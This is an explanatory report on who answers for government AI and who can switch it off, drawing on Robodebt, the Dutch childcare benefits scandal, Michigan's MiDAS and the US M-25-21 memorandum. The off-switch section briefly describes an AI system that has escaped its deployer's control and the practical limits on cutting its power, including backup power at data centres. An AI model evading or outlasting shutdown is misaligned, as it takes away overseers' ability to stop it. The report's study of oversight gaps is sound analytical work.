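# Accountability for AI used in government, and who can switch it off

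## What does it mean for government AI to be accountable?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to rank benefit claims, flag suspected fraud, match faces and advise officials. *The Silent Algorithm*, an essay in the Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review, reports that the US federal government alone listed more than 3,600 uses in its inventory for 2025. Accountability for these systems concerns which people and institutions must answer for what the systems do, and to whom. It is closely tied to the question of who can switch a system off.

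In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a legislature passes a law granting income support to poor families and instructs the welfare ministry to keep fraud down. The minister sets a savings target. In the ministry's benefits agency, a programme manager buys a risk-scoring model from a software company and decides that any claim scoring above 80 out of 100 will go to a caseworker. The agency is the system's deployer, meaning the public body that uses it, and the company is its supplier. One family's claim scores 91 because a data feed wrongly shows the mother holding both her old job and her new one. The caseworker, who has forty files to clear that day, sees the score, suspends the payment and opens the next file, and the family cannot pay its rent.

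An AI model cannot answer for a government decision in any useful sense. A slide in a 1979 IBM presentation, reproduced on the American Philosophical Association's blog in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), stated that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, calls an agent accountable if some body can demand information from it, discuss that information with it and sanction it, and says that too often people can do none of this with today's AI. Conversational systems have made the first two easier to imitate, but sanctions remain a problem. An agency can retrain or delete a model, but the model has no job or reputation to lose, so a person or an institution has to answer for its decisions.

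*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, describes how democracies link voters to officials through a chain of delegation. Voters delegate power to representatives, who in a parliamentary system delegate most of it to ministers, who pass much of theirs to civil servants. Accountability runs back along the same chain. The caseworker answers to the programme manager, the manager to the agency head, the agency head to the minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to the voters at the next election. Everyone between the caseworker and the voters both gives accounts and hears them. The supplier of an AI system is outside this chain, connected to it by a contract.

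Software has changed who makes the decisions in this chain. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021), drawing on earlier research into digital bureaucracies, describes how caseworkers once dealt with claimants directly and had wide discretion. Much of that discretion now belongs to the IT experts who turn the statute into software and the analysts who gather and combine the data. In the example, the family was hurt by two choices the caseworker did not make: the threshold of 80 and the use of an unchecked data feed.

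### What counts as giving an account

Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Suppose the family complains to its member of parliament, and a committee summons the agency head. The agency head is the actor and the committee is the forum. The agency head must have a duty to attend, because an agency that publishes a favorable web page about its fraud model, at a time of its choosing, has not accounted to anyone. The agency head must then explain and justify the agency's conduct, including the purchase of the model, its threshold and its data feed as well as the suspended payment.

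The committee must also be able to press for better answers, and much of the trouble AI causes for accountability arises at this step. The agency head may know only that the score was high, while the supplier may know more but keep it private. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not disclose why the digital welfare systems they ran for some US states had failed. If the committee does get the answers it needs, it then reaches a judgement, perhaps that the agency launched the model without testing its data. The agency head must then stand to lose something or have to put the problem right.

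Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require it, because without it an official is only volunteering information. He chose the softer word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still secure redress. Consequences can include a fine, a resignation, or hostile questioning in front of television cameras.

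By this test, transparency, consultation and control are not enough for accountability. A government can publish an algorithm register, a list of the automated systems it uses, without any particular body having to scrutinise it. Bovens treats this kind of transparency as only a precondition for accountability. Consulting claimants' groups before the purchase is valuable, but it informs a decision the agency has yet to make, whereas an account concerns past conduct. Control is a wider category than accountability, because a minister can control the agency by ordering it to raise its threshold to 95 without anyone explaining their conduct.

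### Answering, blame and liability

People who ask who is "responsible" for the family's lost income may want an explanation, someone to blame or compensation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these. Someone who is answerable owes others an account of their reasons. The programme manager might offer a justification, arguing that the threshold was sound and no better one was available. Or she might offer an excuse, conceding that someone should have tested the data feed but showing that she could not reasonably have known it was faulty. She is open to blame only if she can offer neither.

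On this view, which Baum and colleagues call strict answerability, she owes the answer even if she did everything right. She owes it because she had an earlier chance to take precautions against this type of harm, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular error. They treat liability, meaning who must compensate whom, as a separate question for the law. An agency may owe the family money even though no official was at fault, and an official who is plainly to blame may not have to pay anything personally.

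Accountability, in Bovens's sense, requires a duty to answer, a forum that can compel the answer, and some consequence if the answer is poor. A programme manager may owe a family her reasons for a decision but never face anyone with the power to make her give them.

### The problem of many hands

Even a determined forum may struggle to find the right person to hold accountable. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Bovens adds that staff move on before their ideas take effect or visibly fail, so an organisation's conduct often comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

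Bovens lists four ways a forum can decide whom to hold accountable. It can treat the agency as a single actor, as courts and auditors often do, and skip the search for individuals. It can start at the top and make the minister answer for everything, as parliaments usually do, though the minister may never have heard of the threshold. It can hold any member of the organisation answerable for the whole, which he thinks is barely compatible with modern ideas of guilt except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each official by their own contribution, which is the fairest approach but takes by far the most work.

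Thompson prefers personal responsibility. A later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), holds a person responsible for an outcome if her acts or omissions helped cause it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The caseworker may plead that any colleague would have suspended the payment. Every colleague could say the same, which would leave nobody responsible, so Thompson counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have required it had nobody else been ready to do it. The programme manager may plead that she did not know about the double-counted job. Thompson would reply that she needed to foresee only that errors of that kind were likely, and faulty records are not unusual in a benefits office. It also helps to describe the failure precisely, because many people contributed to the family losing its income, but perhaps only one or two were responsible for the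 failure to test the data feed before launch.

Thompson concedes that the method has a limit, because even after a forum has assigned every individual fault, the faults can add up to less than the harm. A few small lapses that software repeats across thousands of claims would be a good example.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. An ordinary machine's operating manual specifies what it will do, so the operator is responsible when the machine behaves as specified and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. A learning machine, however, changes its own rules in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in a tower block and one day strands an executive on the 34th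 floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and no operator commanded it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face cases in which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

Less of this carries over to the benefit claim than one might expect. The lift adjusts itself while it runs, whereas a supplier can train a risk model once, freeze it and test it before any family loses a payment. The opacity does carry over, since a neural network's knowledge is stored in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, and engineers have to infer its behaviour from tests. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies produced gaps of this kind long before their machines could learn, and in the example a bad data feed and a busy office caused most of the harm.

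Having a person check each output is only a partial remedy. Matthias anticipated it in discussing a machine that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, and pointed out that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. The benefits agency has a similar problem, because it bought the model to save its caseworkers' attention. Checking does sometimes catch errors. A UK public-sector interviewee in *Fault Lines* (2026) described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot assistant to summarise an assessment, read the result, and found that it said something completely different. But Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, objects that a reviewer at the end of the process sees only results, after others have fixed the objectives and trade-offs during design.

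Other philosophers deny that the gap matters. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's argument that bridges also occasionally collapse with nobody to blame, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They reply that engineers can draw on established standards of care for bridges, but the dispute is about whether anyone can set comparable standards for AI.

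Organisations can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong, which Thompson calls prospective design responsibility. An organisation names particular people to watch how it works and to fix defects or recommend changes. If they neglect that job, everyone knows whom to blame, however many people contributed to the disaster. Baum and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They argue that once the duties are in place, the continuing risk is an abundance of responsibility, in which the user and the provider are each fully answerable for the same harm. The benefits agency could record before launch that the programme manager is responsible for the threshold and for a monthly check of wrongful suspensions, the data office for the feed, and the supplier for the model's performance as described in the contract.

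This ensures that someone has to answer for the system, though it doesn't make anyone blameworthy if everyone took proper care. It also depends on conditions that a real agency could easily fail to meet. The named official must have the power to change the system, or they are only a scapegoat chosen in advance. Thompson wants overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these aims conflict, because inside knowledge tends to come from friends inside. Baum and colleagues worry about "oversight theatre", in which staff keep the documents but nobody exercises the control. Their theory also concerns one person supervising AI agents, and they say it needs further work before it covers an institution doing so, such as a welfare agency.

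### Who should hear the account

The main candidates for holding government AI to account are elected officials, independent auditors and the public. Elected officials have the authority to write laws, approve spending and force ministers out. But they tend to act late because, as Santoro observes, complaints reach politicians once the results are visible, long after designers and managers have set the system's priorities.

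Auditors have expertise and access to an agency's files and staff. Most countries have a supreme audit institution, an independent public audit office such as the US Government Accountability Office. Bovens notes that these offices usually lack the power to enforce their recommendations; they report to parliament, which presses the minister, who presses the agency.

Members of the public can vote, and they experience the harm directly. The family knew that something was wrong on the day the payment stopped, perhaps months before any auditor could have known. But HKS Student Policy Review points out that people in this position may not know that AI played a part or whom to hold responsible. Voting in a general election is also a poor way to complain about a problem as specific as a data feed. Bovens doubts that citizens' panels and interest groups are always real forums, because many can neither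 pass judgement nor impose a sanction. He also counts courts as forums, and considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because judges apply detailed standards.

These bodies will judge the same conduct by different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Santoro's distinction between administrative and political errors helps divide the work among them. An auditor is well placed to find administrative errors, such as the double-counted job. The threshold of 80 is a political matter because it reflects a judgment about how many honest families the state may put through a suspension for each fraud it catches. An auditor can count those families, but officials whom voters can remove should decide whether the number is acceptable.

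### Ordering a stop and carrying it out

An off-switch is any authority or technical means of pausing, restricting or ending the use of an AI system. It is a form of control more than of accountability, but the two overlap when a forum can block an actor's decisions, because Bovens counts veto powers among the consequences an actor can face.

The people with the authority to stop a system are often not the people who are able to stop it. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to score claims for risk. A minister can order the model's suspension but would not know how to shut it down. An engineer at the supplier could shut it down in minutes but has no authority to decide benefits policy. A caseworker can disregard one score, which takes extra time, but the model keeps scoring everyone else. Even after a smooth shutdown, the agency still has claims to process, so it needs staff, records and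 procedures that can keep payments going without the AI.

A government order to restrict an AI system can affect more people than it targets if the company has no means of applying it selectively. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an analysis by Alan Rozenshtein.

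An order to stop an AI system can also fail to take effect. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes possible shutdown mechanisms at each layer of the technology under an AI system, so an order has to reach whoever runs the relevant layer. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines cutting the electricity to a system that has escaped its deployer's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this fast enough, and that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. Data centres can also keep running on backup power after losing their grid connection, as happened in two recent incidents.

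## How were past failures found and stopped?

During the 2010s, governments in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan used automated systems to look for overpaid or fraudulent benefits, and each wrongly accused tens of thousands of people. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system applied fixed rules written by people, so they were not artificial intelligence in the modern sense. The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to help choose which families to check, but a harsh repayment rule caused most of the financial damage.

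### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Australian welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they had earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, compared these reports with income figures that employers had given the tax office. If the two did not match, the department asked the recipient to explain. If the recipient did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had stated, often a whole year, and calculated a debt from the result.

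An example with invented numbers shows the error. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she correctly reports no earnings and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$150. The software spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, or A$1,000 each. Someone with that income would be entitled to only A$175 a fortnight, so she appears to have been overpaid A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights she received the benefit. She owes nothing, but this appears as a debt of A$5,525, which a 10% penalty raises to A$6,077.50.

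Real cases could be just as inaccurate. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) describes the case of its client Deanna Amato, a local government worker who had once received benefits as a student. Centrelink sent eight letters to an address she had left. When she didn't reply, it averaged her income and raised a debt of A$2,754. She learned of the debt when Centrelink seized her tax refund of A$1,709.87. After she sued, officials contacted her former employer and her bank and recalculated the overpayment as A$1.48.

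Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, speaking to recipients and, if necessary, asking employers for details. Robodebt's designers proposed 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible because the expected savings depended on this. They deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. A royal commission, a public inquiry that questioned 115 witnesses, later reconstructed these changes, and an overview of its report appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

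The department had good reason to expect that many people would not respond, because only about 40% had made contact during trials in 2015. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Over the life of the scheme, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation.

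### Why five years of warnings did not stop it

The first warning came before the scheme began. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, that the proposal would need new legislation. But the version that went to cabinet a few weeks later said no legislation was needed. The Royal Commission found that the drafters had got around the problem by not mentioning averaging and falsely stating that the method of assessing income would not change.

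The public found out about the problem at the end of 2016, after the department had gone from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. Newspapers ran many stories about people chased for money they did not owe, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare groups, wrote to the minister explaining the averaging error. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, also warned about it in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. Ministers instead attacked the critics in the media. Officials began about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), so roughly four in five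 came after the problem was public.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, was one of several institutions that could have intervened. He opened an inquiry into Robodebt in early 2017 and asked whether the scheme was legal. Social Services sent him a new in-house opinion that supported averaging as a last resort, but at first left out the 2014 advice, in which lawyers had raised concerns. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but falsely told him that the proposal had since changed to meet those concerns. He reported in April 2017 that the system calculated debts accurately from the available information. Ministers then cited his report as proof that Robodebt was lawful, so his inquiry ended up protecting the scheme.

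The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where citizens could contest official decisions, got the law right but had little effect. Several of its members cancelled debts, finding that income averaging alone could not prove that a person owed anything. The department complied in each case but went on averaging everyone else's income. It never appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, which could have settled the question. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. An agency can continue an unlawful practice for years by accepting each loss without appealing.

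In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and officials left it as a draft. The following year two recipients took the government to the Federal Court. The department recalculated the first recipient, Madeleine Masterton's, debt as zero, hoping to end her lawsuit without a ruling. But its lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income. On November 19 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. Six days later it conceded the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and on November 27 the court made orders that both sides had agreed to.

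The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, writing under the next government, credited the Federal Court with stopping Robodebt. This is broadly right, though the minister announced the change eight days before the court's orders, and Amato's case never had a full hearing. The government seems to have acted because it expected a public ruling against it, which the Ombudsman and the tribunal had not been able to threaten.

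### Who paid for Robodebt

The government promised in 2020 to refund the money it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. It also paid A$112 million to settle a class action, and a judge approved the settlement in June 2021. In a summary of that ruling, the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge called the scheme a "shameful chapter" and said ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful, and preferred to assume a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy.

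That judgment came before the Royal Commission, which the government set up in August 2022. The commission obtained over 958,000 documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The lawyers used the new evidence to allege misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires an official to have known that an act was unlawful and would probably cause harm, or to have been recklessly indifferent to those facts. The government settled in 2025, and Beach approved the deal on June 23, 2026. It sets aside up to A$475 million for compensation and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs, on top of the earlier A$112 million.

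People who repaid a false debt can claim a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss, or ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a larger payment. The settlement also covers some relatives who developed a psychiatric illness after a death that a Robodebt materially contributed to. The last individual payments are due in July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. About 125,000 people have registered, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Taxpayers fund the settlement. The case never reached trial, so no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance.

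Attempts to hold individuals to account were slower and achieved less. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in July 2023. The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won't pursue robodebt referrals* (2024) reported that the NACC declined to investigate in June 2024, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. The NACC began an investigation in April 2025, according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026). *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026), released on March 11, 2026, announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The NACC found that Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials about averaging in 2015, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman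 in 2017.

Neither is likely to face trial. Their testimony to the National Anti-Corruption Commission helped establish what happened, but the commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains that prosecutors cannot use it, and that the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Inquiries often face this trade-off between getting an explanation and keeping punishment possible.

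Morrison, who had become prime minister in 2018, was the only politician among the six people investigated, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The Royal Commission had found that he allowed cabinet to be misled, because he knew the plan involved averaging and did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption body cleared him and blamed the departments' shortcomings for his failure to notice the misleading advice. The two findings are compatible, since a minister can fail in his duty to ask questions without acting corruptly. Morrison, the most senior person involved, was therefore criticised but not formally sanctioned.

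The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman. It asked the government only to "consider" a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and settles the exact amount later. Parents must pay part of the cost themselves. If a family received €10,000 for the year but could not document €300 of its own contribution, the authority read the law as requiring it to reclaim the whole €10,000. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading for years. Officials also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often on weak evidence, and then refused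 them affordable repayment plans.

The authority used machine learning at an earlier stage, to help decide whom to check. From 2013, a risk-classification model trained on past applications predicted which new ones were likely to contain errors. The highest-scoring applications went to a caseworker, who was not told why they scored high. The model took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

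The model was only one of the ways families came under suspicion, however. In the best-known group of cases, a team of human fraud investigators suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and in 2014 officials stopped the allowances of around 300 families who used it. It is hard to say how many of the scandal's victims the model selected. However a family came under suspicion, the all-or-nothing rule meant that a missing receipt led to a debt that could reach tens of thousands of euros.

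Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the Eindhoven parents, began challenging the authority in 2014. In March 2017 one of its legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo saying it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow the advice, and members of parliament did not learn of the memo until 2020. The National Ombudsman published a critical report in August 2017 and also recommended compensation. Unlike his Australian counterpart, he reached the right conclusion, but he could not make the authority act on it.

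Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL kept publishing their findings. In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and held that the tax authority could reclaim a proportionate amount. The law had allowed more leniency than the court had recognised, so the court's earlier rulings had helped to sustain the practice. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts.

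The cabinet of Prime Minister Mark Rutte resigned over the report in January 2021. This was a weaker sanction than it may seem, because an election was already due in March. Rutte's party won the most seats, and he returned to office with a new cabinet in January 2022. Voters were also weighing other issues, including the pandemic, so the election result isn't evidence that they approved of his conduct.

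Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The Data Protection Authority fined it €2.75 million later that year, which in effect moved public money from one part of the state to another. The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, and the total cost runs to billions of euros. Compensation has been so slow that the delay became a political problem. Palmen, who wrote the ignored memo, became the junior minister responsible for compensation in December 2024, and in January 2025 an advisory committee was still proposing ways to speed it up. Dutch auditors have begun to examine government algorithms more widely.

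### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013 to run its unemployment insurance. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and treated many discrepancies as possible fraud. It followed fixed rules, one of which resembled Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the software could spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. A man who earned US$6,500 in five weeks and was then laid off would appear to have earned US$500 every week, including the eight in which he truthfully reported no income.

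MiDAS went further than Robodebt because it issued findings of fraud as well as debt. It sent claimants a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If a claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the software could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, so a disputed US$1,000 could become a bill of US$5,000 before interest. It could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

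Claimants and a trade union sued Michigan's unemployment agency in federal court in April 2015. That August, 22 months after launching MiDAS, the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone, though it kept using the system for other work. The state's auditor general published critical reports in 2016, after the worst practice had ended. The agency reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings and reversed 93% of them. Estimates of how many people were wrongly accused over the whole period go as high as about 40,000.

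Human review would have helped, but the agency's later checks also found many wrong accusations in cases where staff had been involved. An employee who starts from the same spread-out wages and unanswered questionnaire as the system may well reach the same conclusion.

The state settled the federal lawsuit in early 2017, replaced the agency's director, and refunded about US$21 million that year. A separate class action ended in a US$20 million settlement in late 2022, after Michigan's highest court ruled that victims could seek damages from the state.

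### Comparing the three cases

The delay in this table runs from the first warning listed to the date on which the main harmful practice stopped.

| Case | First warning | Forum that stopped it | Delay | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Late 2014, from government lawyers; December 2016 in public | Federal Court, through a case the government conceded in November 2019 | About 5 years, or 3 from the public warnings | About A$751 million in refunds; settlements of A$112 million and up to A$548.5 million; corruption findings against two officials, with no referral for prosecution |
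| Dutch childcare benefits | 2014, from a parents' lawyer; August 2017 from the Ombudsman | Council of State in October 2019, after pressure from parliament and the press | About 5 years, or 2 from the Ombudsman's report | At least €30,000 for each recognised victim; a €2.75 million fine; the cabinet resigned, and its prime minister returned |
| MiDAS | April 2015 at the latest, when claimants sued | The agency itself in August 2015, while a federal lawsuit was pending | About 4 months from the lawsuit; 22 months from launch | About US$21 million in early refunds; a US$20 million settlement; a new agency director |

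Courts appear in every row, but three cases cannot show that courts are better than auditors or parliaments at stopping bad systems. These failures are famous partly because they ended in litigation and official inquiries. If an auditor had persuaded an agency to drop a faulty model before launch, there would have been no victims to sue and probably no scandal to study. Other systems may still be making similar errors unnoticed. For the same reason, the cases don't show how often automated benefit systems fail, or whether they do worse than the caseworkers they replace.

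These cases are also a limited guide to modern AI. Anyone who knew Robodebt's averaging rule could have shown by hand why it was wrong, yet the scheme still took years to stop. A faulty machine-learning model would be harder to diagnose, though nobody can tell from these cases how much longer that would take. The victims in these cases eventually received demands for money, which they could contest, but people may never find out that a model has moved them to the back of a queue.

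## Who inside an agency can approve, exempt or stop a system?

Government lawyers warned about Robodebt before it began, and Sandra Palmen told the Dutch tax authority in 2017 that it had wronged parents, but none of them had the power to stop what they objected to. Some governments now have rules on who inside an agency must approve an AI system, who may exempt it from safeguards and when the agency must turn it off. For most US federal agencies, these rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. Russell Vought signed it in April 2025 as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management.

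### Which systems need safeguards

M-25-21 applies its main safeguards only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. It lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes can meet this test, including identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and detecting fraudulent claims for government services. The fraud-scoring model in the earlier example would start on this list if the benefits agency were American.

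Much depends on the word "principal". The agency could argue that the caseworker decides whether to suspend a payment, and that the score only tells her which files to open. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the test under the Biden administration's rules, which M-25-21 replaced, was whether AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. The agency would find it much harder to argue that the fraud score falls outside that test. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden-era policies, said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process.

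M-25-21's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the memorandum would not have required these safeguards for Robodebt or MiDAS. It would have applied to the Dutch risk model, but not to the all-or-nothing repayment rule that caused most of the harm. It also excludes AI in national security systems, which other policies govern, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its rules for high-impact AI.

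### Testing, review and a signature

Before launching a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use. Suppliers often keep their code and training data private, but the agency can still query the model and study its outputs, or send the supplier test data and get the results back. The second option is less work, but the agency then relies on the supplier's account of its own product.

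The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers what the system is for, whether it is expected to work better than the existing process, how good the data are, how it might affect people's privacy and civil rights, what it costs and when the agency will reassess it. In the benefits example, whoever writes the assessment should discover that the data feed can show a claimant holding her old job and her new one at the same time.

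Someone in the agency who took no part in developing the system then reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who must sign to accept the remaining risk. The signature provides some of the prospective responsibility Thompson wanted, because it names the official responsible before anything goes wrong. But M-25-21 does not give the reviewer a veto. It also tells agencies to place risk acceptance at "the lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to choose whoever is accountable for the results the AI is meant to deliver. In the benefits agency this would probably be the programme manager, who knows the system well but is under pressure to meet the minister's savings target.

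Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for errors and unlawful effects, train the staff who use it and collect feedback. People harmed by a decision should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Where practicable, the agency must also provide a fail-safe to limit the risk of significant harm. For example, the benefits agency might have the software stop sending new cases to caseworkers if the number of suspensions suddenly doubles.

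Under M-25-21, the agency must stop any high-impact use that does not meet these requirements, but the memorandum does not name the official who must give the order. The agency head can give it, and presumably so can the official in charge of the programme. The memorandum does not give caseworkers the power to halt a system, although they might be the first to notice that its scores are wrong.

### Pilots, determinations and waivers

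Agencies can avoid some or all of these safeguards by running the system as a pilot, determining that it is not high-impact, or obtaining a waiver. All three routes involve the agency's Chief AI Officer, a senior official every agency must appoint.

M-25-21 exempts a pilot from the minimum safeguards if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies it. The memo sets no maximum scale or duration. People who encounter the system should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency should still apply the safeguards "where practicable". The exemption is reasonable because an agency cannot learn how a system performs in an office without trying it in one, but a pilot in a benefits agency can still suspend a real family's payment.

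An agency can use a determination to remove a system from the high-impact category, even if M-25-21 presumes that kind of system to be high-impact. An "appropriate agency official" writes down why the AI is not a principal basis for a decision and notifies the Chief AI Officer. The Chief AI Officer does not have to approve the determination, but can overrule it at any time and must show it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons.

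Waivers are harder to get. Only the Chief AI Officer can grant one, and the officer cannot delegate that power. The officer must assess the risks of the particular system and find in writing that meeting a requirement would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify every year that it is still valid and publish a summary. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* set a deadline of April 3, 2026 for the first summaries. Agencies must also publish a count of systems with waivers, including systems they keep secret.

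A determination therefore takes less effort than a waiver and achieves more, since it removes every high-impact safeguard at once. Agencies seem to have responded by favoring determinations. They made 110 in the 2025 inventory, but waivers are almost unknown. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found that none of the 20 compliance plans agencies had published by autumn 2025 reported an approved waiver. In April 2026, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* identified one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department had classed that tool as not high-impact, so it is not clear why it needed a waiver.

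Determinations that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact may become more common. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. M-25-21, however, presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, and it allows a system to count as high-impact even with human oversight. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM argues that when an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning, the decision has its own justification and the AI's recommendation is no longer a principal basis for it.

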